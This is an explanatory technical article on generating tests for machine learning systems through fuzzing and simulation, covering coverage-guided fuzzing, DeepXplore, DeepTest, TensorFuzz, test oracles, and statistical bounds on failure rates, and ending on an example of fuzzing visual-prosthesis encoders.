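# Fuzzing and simulation as ways of generating tests for machine learning systems

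## What a generated test consists of

Fuzzing and simulation generate tests for a machine learning system automatically, instead of collecting them. Fuzzing makes new inputs by changing existing ones, such as by adding noise to a photograph or replacing a word in a sentence. Simulation puts the system in an artificial environment, such as a computer model of a road with traffic, and records how the system acts over time. Engineers used both on ordinary software and machinery long before neural networks became common, and since about 2017 researchers have adapted them to image classifiers, driving software and language models. The system under test is either the model itself or the larger product that contains it.

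Developers usually estimate how well a model works by keeping part of their collected data out of training and counting the model's errors on that part. This held-out set gives a fair estimate of average performance on similar data, but it is bad at finding rare failures. Suppose a model misreads road signs that are half covered in snow, and one image in 100,000 shows such a sign. The probability that a held-out set of 10,000 images contains no such sign is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. If the set does contain one, the error lowers measured accuracy by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which is easy to miss. Held-out data also usually come from the same collection effort as the training data and have the same gaps. If developers collected no images in winter, for example, neither set will contain snow.

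*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) gives this gap a definition. Divide the situations that a system can meet in use into states x, each with probability P(x), and let N(x) be the number of times that state x occurs in the n examples of a dataset. The blind-spot mass at threshold τ is then

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\},$$

the share of real use that falls on states with fewer than τ examples. With τ = 1 it is the share of real use that the dataset misses entirely. The figure depends on how finely one divides the states. Merging "snow at night" and "snow by day" into "snow" can only make the data look more complete.

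Testers who generate tests don't have to wait for rare inputs to turn up, but they have to supply some of what a labelled dataset already contains. A test input generator is a procedure that produces new inputs. It usually starts from an existing input, called a seed, and applies a change, called a mutation, such as a blur or a swapped word. Testers also need an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether the system's response counts as a failure. Because a generator can run forever, they use a coverage criterion to judge whether more tests are adding anything. It measures how much of the system's behaviour, internal states or input space the tests have exercised so far.

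### From line noise to coverage-guided fuzzing

According to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), programmers using punched cards in the 1950s knew from experience that random input is good at exposing faults. Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin-Madison later coined the word "fuzz". In his *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, he recalls working from home over a dial-up line during a thunderstorm one night in the autumn of 1988. The rain caused noise on the line, which added stray characters to his commands and crashed standard Unix programs.

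Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, tested programs on random input. They wrote a program called fuzz that emits a stream of random characters, and another that passes such a stream to interactive software as if somebody were typing it at a terminal. They tried 88 utilities across seven versions of Unix, using streams of various lengths, with and without unprintable characters. On the six versions that they tested broadly, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. One bug came from the same programming practice that had created a security hole used by the Internet worm. Their oracle was deliberately coarse. A program failed if it terminated abnormally or seemed to loop forever, and passed otherwise, whatever it printed.

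Purely random inputs often fail a program's first checks. If a program reads a file only when its first four bytes have particular values, a random file passes with a probability of one in 256^4, or about one in 4.3 billion. Coverage-guided fuzzing builds on inputs that get further than earlier ones. The fuzzer repeatedly takes a seed from a pool, mutates it and runs the program on it, which a special compiler has instrumented to record which parts of the code execute. If the mutated input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the pool and later mutates it further; otherwise the fuzzer discards it. If the program checks the four bytes one after another, each correct byte leads to a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input. A fuzzer that changes the right byte needs about 256 tries for each of the four, or about a thousand in total. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) and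 libFuzzer are the best-known tools that work this way.

Purely random fuzzing still finds failures that coverage-guided fuzzing misses. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, ran the original fuzz tools and AFL++, a descendant of AFL, on ten Linux utilities. They tested the standard version of each utility and a version that AI coding agents had written from the manual. They found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the standard versions and 5 in the AI-written ones. AFL++ exposed 17 of them and the older tools 11. The only failures that both found were four hangs. Three of the seven crashes that AFL++ missed were in the file viewer `less`, which needs a terminal that the AFL++ set-up could not supply, so a longer run would not have found them.

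### Coverage when the code hardly varies

The loop stops making progress when it is applied directly to a neural network. A basic network is a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every element of the result. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz* that the underlying software may contain many branches, but most of them depend on the size of the matrices, which the architecture fixes, and hardly at all on the numbers inside. A photograph of a cat and a photograph of a lorry therefore run nearly the same lines of code. One test may cover almost all of the code, and after that a tool like AFL has no basis for preferring one mutation over another.

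The cat and the lorry produce different activations, the values that pass through the network, so coverage criteria for networks measure these. The first such criterion was neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers on such methods and identified their underlying assumption, that exercising more of a model's behaviour makes tests more likely to uncover errors. This is easier to justify for ordinary code, because a test cannot expose a faulty line that it never runs. An error in a network typically results from many weights acting together, and each neuron involved may already have been active on inputs that the model handled well.

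Testing a trained model in this way differs from fuzzing the code of machine learning libraries, as Qin, Naziri and colleagues (2025) did in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs*. It also differs from using machine learning to improve the testing of ordinary software, a field that Wienczkowski (2026) surveys in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*.

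### Simulation and the closed loop

A test for an image classifier can be a single picture, which the classifier labels. A driving system acts many times a second, and each action affects what it sees next, so each test is a scenario, which describes an environment, the actors in it and their behaviour over time. For example, a scenario might have a wet two-lane road with a cyclist ahead and a van that pulls out after four seconds. The generator creates new tests by varying the scenario.

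An option that takes less work is to feed the system recorded inputs. The tester shows the system camera footage from a human's drive, frame by frame, and compares its steering with the human's. But the system's steering has no effect on the footage. If the system steered a real car one degree off course at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the car would move sideways by about 35 centimetres every second and be about a metre out of position after three seconds. The next recorded frame still shows the view from the middle of the lane, where the human drove. The tester sees a one-degree discrepancy but can't tell whether the system would have recovered or left the road.

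In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it observes next. The simulator shows the system its surroundings, the system chooses an action, the simulator calculates the new position of everything in the scene, and the cycle repeats until the scenario ends. Small errors can therefore build up as they would in use. When the system is a language model operating a computer, a file it deletes has to be missing when it looks again. But the simulator has to generate views and reactions that nobody recorded, and it may get them wrong. Such errors are the source of the reality gap between a simulated test and the corresponding real situation.

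Coverage in simulation often means how many of the possible scenarios the tests have visited. Five kinds of weather, six kinds of road and ten speeds give 300 combinations. The total stays manageable only while the list of factors is short. Ten more factors with five values each raise it to about 2.9 billion.

### Recognising a failure without a label

Unlike the inputs in a held-out dataset, which people have already labelled, a generated input comes with no correct answer. A generator running all night can soon produce more inputs than people have the time or money to label. Many systems have no easy, reliable way to check whether the output for a new input is correct, which software testers call the oracle problem. Miller's crash-or-hang rule avoided the problem by ignoring wrong output, but it is little help with a classifier, which can label a lorry as open sky without crashing or hanging.

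Even checking only for crashes and hangs takes some judgement. In the tests by Shafique and colleagues, random input made the calculator dc raise one large number to the power of another. The calculation would eventually have finished, given enough memory, but the team counted it as a hang because nobody could have told the difference in practice. Collisions in a driving simulator also require judgement. They are easy to detect, but if a simulated pedestrian steps out one metre in front of the car, no driver could have stopped, and the tester learns little about the system from the collision.

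Differential testing gives the same input to several similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign of failure, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. If two programs that read handwritten digits receive the same scan and one returns 1 while the other returns 7, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement proves much less, because similar systems can fail in the same way. In the study by Shafique and colleagues, both versions of the search utility grep hung on patterns with several plus signs in a row because they relied on the same library to process patterns, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. Models trained on the same data can likewise share a mistake.

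A metamorphic relation states how a system's outputs for an input and for a changed version of that input should be related, so it needs only one system. The sine of 37° equals the sine of 143°, so a tester can catch a faulty sine routine by comparing its two results, without knowing what either should be. For a driving model, the relation might be that a slight blur should leave the steering angle almost unchanged. Odena and Goodfellow cite earlier work by Tian and colleagues that used blurred and sheared images to look for errors in self-driving software. A model that is wrong by the same amount on both images will pass. The tester also has to choose a numerical threshold for "almost unchanged"; a strict one will raise false alarms, while a loose one will miss real errors. The relation also has to hold for the change being made. For example, a program that reads an upside-down 6 as a 9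 has made no mistake. Here the oracle depends on validity, that is, on whether the generated input still belongs to the domain the system is meant to handle.

### What an empty result supports

Suppose that a tester runs 10,000 independent tests and the oracle flags none. The failure rate need not be zero, but it is unlikely to be large. If each test fails with probability p, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level:

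$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, so a system that handles a million cases a day could still fail up to 300 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

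The rule of three uses only the count of tests. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) also uses how often each behaviour occurred, with a method from ecology. An ecologist sampling insects in a forest wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a species not yet seen. In fuzzing, distinct program behaviours, such as paths through the code, take the place of species. The estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of behaviours that have occurred exactly once in n tests. If 20 behaviours have occurred exactly once in 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test shows a new one is about 20/10,000, or 0.2%. This is because, if a randomly chosen one of the 10,000 tests had come last, its behaviour would have been new only if no other test had shown it, which is true of exactly 20 tests.

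Böhme ran AFL on a library that decodes JPEG images. After twelve hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the library, so any input that would crash it must belong to a behaviour not yet seen. Böhme therefore treats the chance of a new behaviour as an upper bound on the chance of a crash. This bound is loose, since the rule of three gives about 0.05 in a million for the same 63.6 million inputs. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for showing how much behaviour the generator has still to reach and whether another day of running is worthwhile. It also depends on what counts as a distinct behaviour. For a program, testers can use code paths, but for a network they have to choose a definition, and a coarse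 one will make the testing look nearly finished.

Both formulas assume that every test is drawn from one fixed distribution, which is not true of an adaptive search. A coverage-guided fuzzer changes its pool as it runs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the probability of discovering a specific error therefore rises during a run, and proposes new estimators to deal with this. Böhme had argued earlier that the resulting bias shrinks as discoveries slow down, and found that the estimates became more accurate over long runs of AFL on six programs. That is decent evidence for AFL, but it does not necessarily apply to a search that follows a network's activations or steers simulated traffic towards a collision. If such a search finds no failures, that may well be more encouraging than finding none in random draws, because the search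 is aimed at failures, but neither formula can convert the result into a failure rate.

The fixed distribution is also specific to the generator. Böhme compares a fuzzer to a net that may not catch species smaller than its mesh, and his estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can produce. A bound of 0.03% on blurred photographs applies only to photographs blurred in that particular way. To estimate failures per kilometre on a real road, the tester has to draw scenarios as often as they occur on the road, or know how much the generator's frequencies differ and correct for the difference.

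## How DeepXplore finds inputs on which networks disagree

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage and combined it with differential testing in a single search. The tool of the same name takes two or more trained networks that do the same job and an unlabelled seed input that they all classify alike. It changes the seed step by step until one network gives a different answer from the rest. Random mutation would be slow, so DeepXplore chooses each step by calculating how much a slight change to each pixel would change the networks' outputs. This is possible because neural networks are differentiable, but it requires access to the networks' weights as well as their answers.

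### Neuron coverage

Let N be the set of neurons in a network, T a set of tests, and out(n, x) the output of neuron n on test x. The neuron coverage of T at a threshold t is

$$\mathrm{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

The formula printed in the 2017 paper has "for all x" here, which contradicts the paper's description and would make coverage fall as testers added tests.

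The made-up outputs below come from a layer of five neurons given two test images, A and B. For some networks, Pei and colleagues first rescale the outputs within each layer so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, output | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Image A, rescaled | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
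| Image B, output | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Image B, rescaled | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0, image A activates neurons 2, 3 and 4, and image B activates neurons 2, 3 and 5. Together they cover four neurons out of five, or 80%. At a threshold of 0.75 on the rescaled outputs, A activates only neuron 3 and B only neuron 5, so the same two images cover 40%. A coverage figure therefore means little without its threshold. Rescaling also always gives the strongest neuron in a layer the value 1, so it counts as activated however weak its original output was.

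Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage on real networks with code coverage, measured as the share of lines run in the networks' Python code. For most networks, a single random image was enough to run every line but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Ten random inputs were enough to run every line for all the networks, while neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 ranged from 0.3% for a large image classifier to 33.1% for a small digit reader. These results support Odena and Goodfellow's point about code that hardly varies, but they are weaker evidence in favour of neuron coverage. A measure that rises slowly can at least be used to distinguish test sets, but it should also be higher for sets that expose more errors, and later experiments have cast doubt on whether neuron coverage is.

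Which neurons an image activates depends partly on its content. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 activated neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits.

### One objective with three parts

Write F_k(x)[c] for the confidence that network k assigns to class c on input x, where c is the class on which all the networks agree for the seed. DeepXplore picks one network j at random, and at each step a neuron n that no test has activated yet, with output f_n(x). It then changes x to increase

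$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

The sum is the other networks' confidence in the original class, and keeping it high preserves their original predictions. Network j's confidence has a minus sign, so the search lowers it. The last term raises the output of the inactive neuron. Without it, the search might keep finding the same mistake in slightly different images. The tester chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to set the relative weights of the terms.

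The paper's example has two networks that sort photographs into cars and faces, trained on different data. The seed is a photograph of a red car, and both networks label it as a car. Suppose that DeepXplore picks the second network as j. Suppose also that brightening one particular pixel by one unit would lower the first network's confidence in "car" by 0.002, lower the second's by 0.010 and raise the inactive neuron's output by 0.02. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the settings that Pei and colleagues used for images, the objective would change by

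$$-0.002 + 0.010 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.010.$$

The result is positive, so the search brightens the pixel. It makes the same calculation for every pixel at once, multiplies the results by a step size, adds them to the image and runs both networks again. This method is called gradient ascent. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights rather than the image. After enough steps, the second network labels the picture as a face while the first still labels it as a car. DeepXplore saves the image, records which neurons the image activated and moves on to another seed.

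To see why the search looks for inactive neurons, suppose that one neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red. Few ordinary photographs activate both strongly, so a network that labels a red-nosed clown as a car could pass many ordinary tests. Pei and colleagues caution that one cannot always match a neuron to a recognisable feature. A photograph of a pale face and another of a red car would also cover both neurons, so full neuron coverage does not require a picture of a clown.

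If the search could change every pixel freely, it might produce patterns that no camera would record. DeepXplore therefore alters the gradient before applying it, using constraints that depend on the type of input. To imitate a change in lighting, it averages the gradient over the image and makes all pixels brighter or darker by the same amount. To imitate an object blocking part of the lens, it changes only the pixels inside one rectangle, which it can place anywhere. To imitate dirt, it changes several tiny square patches and may only darken them. For Android apps, it may add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components, but not remove any, so the app should keep working.

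Under the lighting constraint, the search varies only brightness, so a tester could instead try every brightness level. The 2019 version of *DeepXplore* cites follow-up work that does this for certain simple changes. Testing every image that such a change can produce can show that none of them causes an error, which gradient ascent from a handful of seeds cannot do.

### What the search found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), general photographs (ImageNet), frames from a car's camera, and PDF files and Android apps to be checked for malicious software. The 15 networks have 132,057 neurons, about 71% in one ImageNet classifier. Starting from 2,000 random seeds, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. In one disagreement, a driving network correctly steered left at a bend but steered right, towards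 the guard rail, when the same image was slightly darker.

The team ran every experiment on a laptop with a graphics card and reported finding about one failing input a second on average. Finding the first disagreement took a fraction of a second for PDF files and six to eight seconds for Android apps.

DeepXplore's tests also activated 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial inputs. Adversarial inputs contain changes too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a network err. This result is unsurprising, since neither alternative is designed to increase neuron coverage.

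A better check is to run DeepXplore with and without the coverage part of the objective. In three such runs on handwritten digits, switching it on raised coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and cut the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues accept fewer disagreements in exchange for more varied tests, measuring variety as the average pixel-by-pixel distance between a generated image and its seed. That distance grew by 7% to 30%. But the search in this experiment could only brighten or darken the images, so a greater distance mostly means a bigger change in brightness and is weak evidence that the tests exposed a wider range of mistakes.

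The generated inputs can also serve as training data. The team added 100 of them to the 60,000 images used to train three digit-recognition networks, labeled each by the networks' majority vote, and trained the networks for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than with 100 random or adversarial images. The original networks already scored between 98.3% and 99.0% on the standard test images, so the 3% can't be a gain over those scores and is best read as a lead over retraining with random or adversarial images.

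In another experiment, the team mislabelled 30% of the nines in a training set as ones and trained a network on it. They then used DeepXplore to generate images that this network labelled 1 and a clean network labelled 9. They searched the training set for the images most similar to these and found 95.6% of the mislabelled nines. Disagreement was especially informative because the team knew in advance which network to trust.

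### Networks that share a mistake

DeepXplore cannot find an error that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues consider this a minor problem, arguing that most networks are built and trained independently and so are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Their own networks were less independent. The three driving networks, for example, are variants of one Nvidia design trained on the same recordings. The search also slows as networks become more alike. DeepXplore needed about 257 steps on average to find a disagreement between two digit readers whose training sets differed by 10,000 images. It needed 616 when the sets differed by 100 images, and found no disagreement within 1,000 steps when they differed by one.

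*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and more often when both models are accurate overall. In one dataset, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two. If the same is true of image classifiers, comparing networks will become less useful as they improve.

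Shared errors harm majority voting more than they harm the search for disagreements. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Out of 1,000 such questions, the majority would be wrong on 157, and all 15 models would be wrong on 16. A tester who investigated every disagreement would find at least 141 of the majority's 157 errors, while one who used the majority's answers as training labels would train a network on all 157. With three networks, as in DeepXplore's experiments, unanimous errors would presumably be more common.

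Unlabelled seeds make this worse. If every network misclassifies a seed in the same way, the network that DeepXplore steers away from the shared prediction may be the first to classify the input correctly, and a majority vote would mark that network as wrong.

Testers still use disagreement as an oracle. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that its method provokes more disagreements, across more pairs of confused classes, than two earlier methods. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats disagreement between language models only as a reason to investigate, because two different outputs may both be acceptable. It treats agreement as weak evidence that either output is correct. In its migration tests, a wrong translation had already been accepted when a second model, tried as a way to cut costs, gave a different result.

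### A steering rule in place of a second network

DeepXplore needs gradients, and the 2019 version of the paper acknowledges that these are hard to calculate directly for changes such as rain or snow. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that uses neither gradients nor a second network. Its seeds are frames from a car's camera, each with the steering angle the human driver chose. DeepTest changes the brightness or contrast of a frame, shifts, scales, shears, rotates or blurs it, or adds rain or fog made with Photoshop filters. It applies these changes in pairs and keeps the images that raise neuron coverage, much as AFL keeps inputs that reach new code. From 100 seeds, this search raised one network's coverage from 46% to 88%.

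The evidence for using neuron coverage as a guide was mixed. Tian and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.78) between neuron coverage and steering angle in one of their three networks, but correlations of only about −0.1 in the other two.

To recognise failures they used a metamorphic relation. Demanding exactly the same steering angle with and without fog would raise too many false alarms, so they allowed for some error:

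$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}_{orig},$$

where θ̂ᵢ is the human driver's angle for frame i, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the changed frame, and MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the unchanged frames. A network fails if its squared error on a changed frame is more than λ times its usual squared error. Since the relation refers to the human's angle, it does not do away with labels. It reuses the label of the seed for every image made from it.

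Some changes, such as a rotation of 30 degrees, should alter the steering angle because the road then points somewhere else. Tian and colleagues therefore discarded any simple change that raised a network's mean squared error by more than a set amount. This removes unfair tests, but it can also remove a fair test that the network fails consistently. If a network steered badly on nearly every blurred frame, its average error on those frames would exceed the limit, and DeepTest would report no problem with blur.

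The three networks had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. Fog accounted for 4,448 of them, rain for 741, the coverage-guided combinations for 820 and single simple changes for 330. Most of the errors, 4,112, came from the second-placed network, Rambo, in fog. Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors themselves and judged 130, or about 2%, to be false alarms. They describe this check as subjective and approximate.

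### How much steering error to allow

The number of errors also depends on the choice of λ, as DeepTest's results for the three networks together show.

| λ | Rain | Fog | Guided combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,133 | 9,018 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 741 | 4,448 | 820 |
| 10 | 63 | 2,801 | 597 |

Raising the tolerance λ from 1 to 10 removes 99% of the rain errors but only 69% of the fog errors. Artificial fog therefore probably disturbed these networks more than artificial rain did. The number of failures in rain depends heavily on the tolerance chosen.

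Setting λ = 5 allows large steering errors. The steering angles run from −25° to 25°, scaled to between −1 and 1. The third-placed network, Chauffeur, had a mean squared error of 0.06 on unchanged frames, so its squared error could reach 0.3. If the published figure is in the scaled units, this allows an error of about 0.55, or 13.7°. The tolerance also grows with a network's ordinary error, so comparing error counts favours less accurate networks. By the same calculation, Rambo could be wrong by 12.5°, and the sixth-placed network, Epoch, which was the least accurate on unchanged frames, by 17.7°.

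*DeepRoad* (2018) directly compares the network's outputs for the original and the changed image, without using the human's steering angle. The outputs may differ by up to a fixed bound ε. This bound is the same for every network, but the tester still has to choose it.

Another problem is that rain and snow can change what a driver should do. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) left both out of its tests for this reason, since a slippery road affects how a vehicle handles. This is less of a problem for DeepTest, whose networks control only the steering, because a wet bend calls for a lower speed but curves just as much as a dry one.

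The right tolerance depends on what the car does next, which can't be determined from a single frame. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) ran steering networks, including Chauffeur, on separate images and in closed-loop simulation, covering more than 700 scenarios. Every large error on the images went with a severe safety violation in the simulator. But many violations occurred without a large error on any image, because small errors added up as the car moved. Errors that exceed a generous tolerance like DeepTest's are therefore likely to be real problems, but a network that stays within it may still leave the road. They also looked for conditions under which image tests could replace simulation, and found none that predicted agreement between the two with a probability above 71%.

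Baresi and colleagues avoided choosing a tolerance by changing the images inside a simulator while four lane-keeping systems drove. They counted 600 collisions and departures from the road in 108 simulations.

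## How TensorFuzz mutates inputs towards unseen activations

TensorFuzz, which Odena and Goodfellow built at Google Brain, follows the same loop as AFL, with random mutations and a growing pool of inputs. It differs in using a network's activations to decide which inputs to keep. The tester supplies some seeds, a type of mutation and an objective function, which is a rule for recognising the failure the tester wants to find. TensorFuzz can work without gradients or a second network, both of which DeepXplore needs, and without the human driver's steering angle that DeepTest needs for every seed.

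### One pass through the loop

TensorFuzz starts each pass by choosing an input from the pool. Odena and Goodfellow found that a uniformly random choice worked acceptably, but that favouring recent additions was faster. If input k joined the pool at time t_k, TensorFuzz chooses it at time t with probability

$$p(c_k, t) = \frac{e^{t_k - t}}{\sum_j e^{t_j - t}}.$$

Suppose the pool holds three inputs, which joined one, two and three steps ago. Their probabilities of being chosen are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Odena and Goodfellow reason that mutating a recent addition is more likely to produce new coverage, and that this advantage fades with time. But the factor e^(−t) cancels in the formula, so an input keeps its advantage until a newer one joins. If mutating the newest input produces no new coverage, the search still chooses it about two-thirds of the time.

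Next, TensorFuzz mutates the chosen input. For an image, it adds a small random number to each pixel. The tester can also limit each pixel's total change from the original seed, so that the image still shows the same thing. TensorFuzz then clips the pixel values to the range of the training images. For text, it deletes, inserts or replaces one character at random, using only characters that occur in the training text.

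TensorFuzz then runs the network on the mutated input and makes two independent checks. If the objective function detects a failure, TensorFuzz saves the input as a test case. If the activations are far enough from all those already stored, TensorFuzz adds the input to the pool for further mutation.

### Measuring novelty by distance

Odena and Goodfellow rejected neuron coverage as a guide because it is too easy to satisfy. They cite a result that 25 random test images activate nearly all the neurons of one digit classifier, after which the loop would have almost nothing left to reward. Treating every new list of activations as new coverage has the opposite problem, since almost any change to an image alters some activation slightly. TensorFuzz therefore keeps an input x only if its activation vector a(x) is more than a set distance L from the nearest stored vector:

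$$\min_{s \,\in\, \mathrm{pool}} \lVert a(x) - a(s) \rVert_2 > L.$$

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the pool contains one seed with activations A = (3, 0, 1). Two mutated images produce activations B = (3, 0.3, 1.4) and C = (0, 4, 1). The distance from A to B is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the distance from A to C is √(3² + 4²) = 5. With a distance threshold of L = 1, TensorFuzz discards the first image as a near copy and keeps the second. With L = 0.1 it keeps both, and the pool soon fills with inputs that produce almost the same activations. With L = 10 it keeps neither, so every later mutation starts from the seed and the search makes no progress.

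The right distance also depends on the mutations. If a single mutation never moves the activations by more than 0.5, then no mutated input can join the pool when L = 1, because its activations are too close to those of the input it came from.

The pool can grow very quickly as L shrinks. Stored vectors lie more than L apart, so spheres of radius L/2 around them do not overlap, and only a limited number fit in a bounded region. In a layer of ten neurons, halving L makes room for roughly 2^10 (about 1,000) times as many vectors. Odena and Goodfellow chose which layers to track by trial and error. They often got good results from tracking only the logits, a classifier's raw scores for each class, or the layer before them. If TensorFuzz tracks only the logits, it treats two images with the same scores as the same, even if their activations differ in earlier layers.

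TensorFuzz saves time by using an approximate search for the nearest vector, which can miss a close neighbour and add a near copy to the pool. The pool has no known maximum size, so a tester can see its growth slow but can't convert its size into a percentage covered.

### Three experiments against random search

Odena and Goodfellow first looked for numerical errors such as NaN ("not a number"), which a computer returns for an undefined calculation like zero times infinity. They trained a digit classifier with a deliberately poor implementation of cross-entropy, the formula that scores predictions during training. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of a probability, so a poor implementation can fail when the probability rounds to zero and the logarithm becomes infinite. The classifier reached 98% accuracy on validation data, and no image in the MNIST dataset triggered an error.

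TensorFuzz found a non-finite value in all 10 of its runs, while 10 random searches of 100,000 samples each found none. If those million samples were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the failure rate under random search. Gradients would help little here because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to becoming NaN. The distance test may suit this fault especially well because the search has to reach more extreme activations to get far from the stored vectors, and extreme scores push a probability to zero.

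Odena and Goodfellow planted the fault themselves, so the experiment does not show how common such faults are. The 2019 conference version, written with Catherine Olsson and David Andersen, provides some evidence by reporting broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories. It also adds property-based testing, in which a programmer states a property that a function should always have and the system generates tests of it. For a loss function, the property might be that every valid input gives a finite result. The team also used the system while speeding up TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. A suitable property there would be that the faster version of an operation returns the same result as the original.

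The second experiment in the 2018 paper tested quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Odena and Goodfellow truncated a 32-bit digit classifier to 16 bits, and the two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. They then let TensorFuzz change each pixel by up to 0.4, so that the digit would nearly always stay recognisable. For 70% of the images it started from, TensorFuzz found a nearby image on which the two versions disagreed, while random search with the same number of mutations found none. The paper charts ten of these runs, and if there were no others, 70% means seven images and the true share could lie between about 35% and 93%.

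These disagreements are weak evidence that the 16-bit version is worse. Rounding changes the class scores only slightly, so it will usually change the label only if the two highest scores are almost equal. In the standard 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are rounded to multiples of 1/128, so scores of 8.213 and 8.211 become the same number. A search that moves from images of one class towards another will pass through images with nearly equal top scores even if both networks are good. The result may therefore depend as much on how close the seeds are to the original network's decision boundary as on quantisation.

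For the third experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a small language model on Shakespeare's writing to continue text one character at a time. TensorFuzz mutated the opening text and measured coverage on the model's internal state after the model processed it. The objective function checked whether the continuation repeated a word too many times in a row or contained any of ten listed words. Odena and Goodfellow fixed the random numbers used in sampling, so the same opening always led to the same continuation.

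TensorFuzz and random search ran for 24 hours each. Both produced repeated words, but TensorFuzz elicited six of the ten listed words and random search only one. Each search ran only once, so luck may explain some of the difference. The equal time limit makes the comparison fair in one important respect, because it includes the time TensorFuzz spends measuring distances.

Comparisons with random search don't show how much the distance test itself contributes, because TensorFuzz also mutates inputs it has already mutated. This alone could take it further from the seeds than a search that always starts from them. To separate the two effects, a tester needs another baseline that keeps every mutated input, whether or not it adds coverage.

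### Electrical limits as an oracle

Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, included such a baseline when they fuzzed neural networks for visual prostheses, which aim to restore some sight to blind people by stimulating the retina or the visual cortex through electrodes. The network under test, called an encoder, converts a camera image into instructions for the electrodes. The retinal encoders set the current, frequency and pulse duration for each of 225 electrodes, while the cortical encoders set only the current for each of 60.

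The oracle consists of four limits, which the team drew from published research, US regulators' specifications and advice from clinical experts. In the table, a is the current through an electrode, p the pulse duration in milliseconds and f the frequency in hertz.

| Limit | Retinal | Cortical |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse fits within its cycle | 2p ≤ 1000/f | always met |
| Charge per electrode, p × a | 0.628 microcoulombs | 0.0204 microcoulombs |
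| Total current | 6 milliamps | 3.6 milliamps |
| Active electrodes | 100 | 30 |

At 100 hertz, for example, a cycle lasts 10 milliseconds. Each pulse has two phases of length p, so a pulse with p = 6 milliseconds is physically impossible because it would need 12 milliseconds. On the retina, a current of 500 microamps is allowed for 1 millisecond, which delivers 0.5 microcoulombs, but not for 1.5 milliseconds, which delivers 0.75 microcoulombs.

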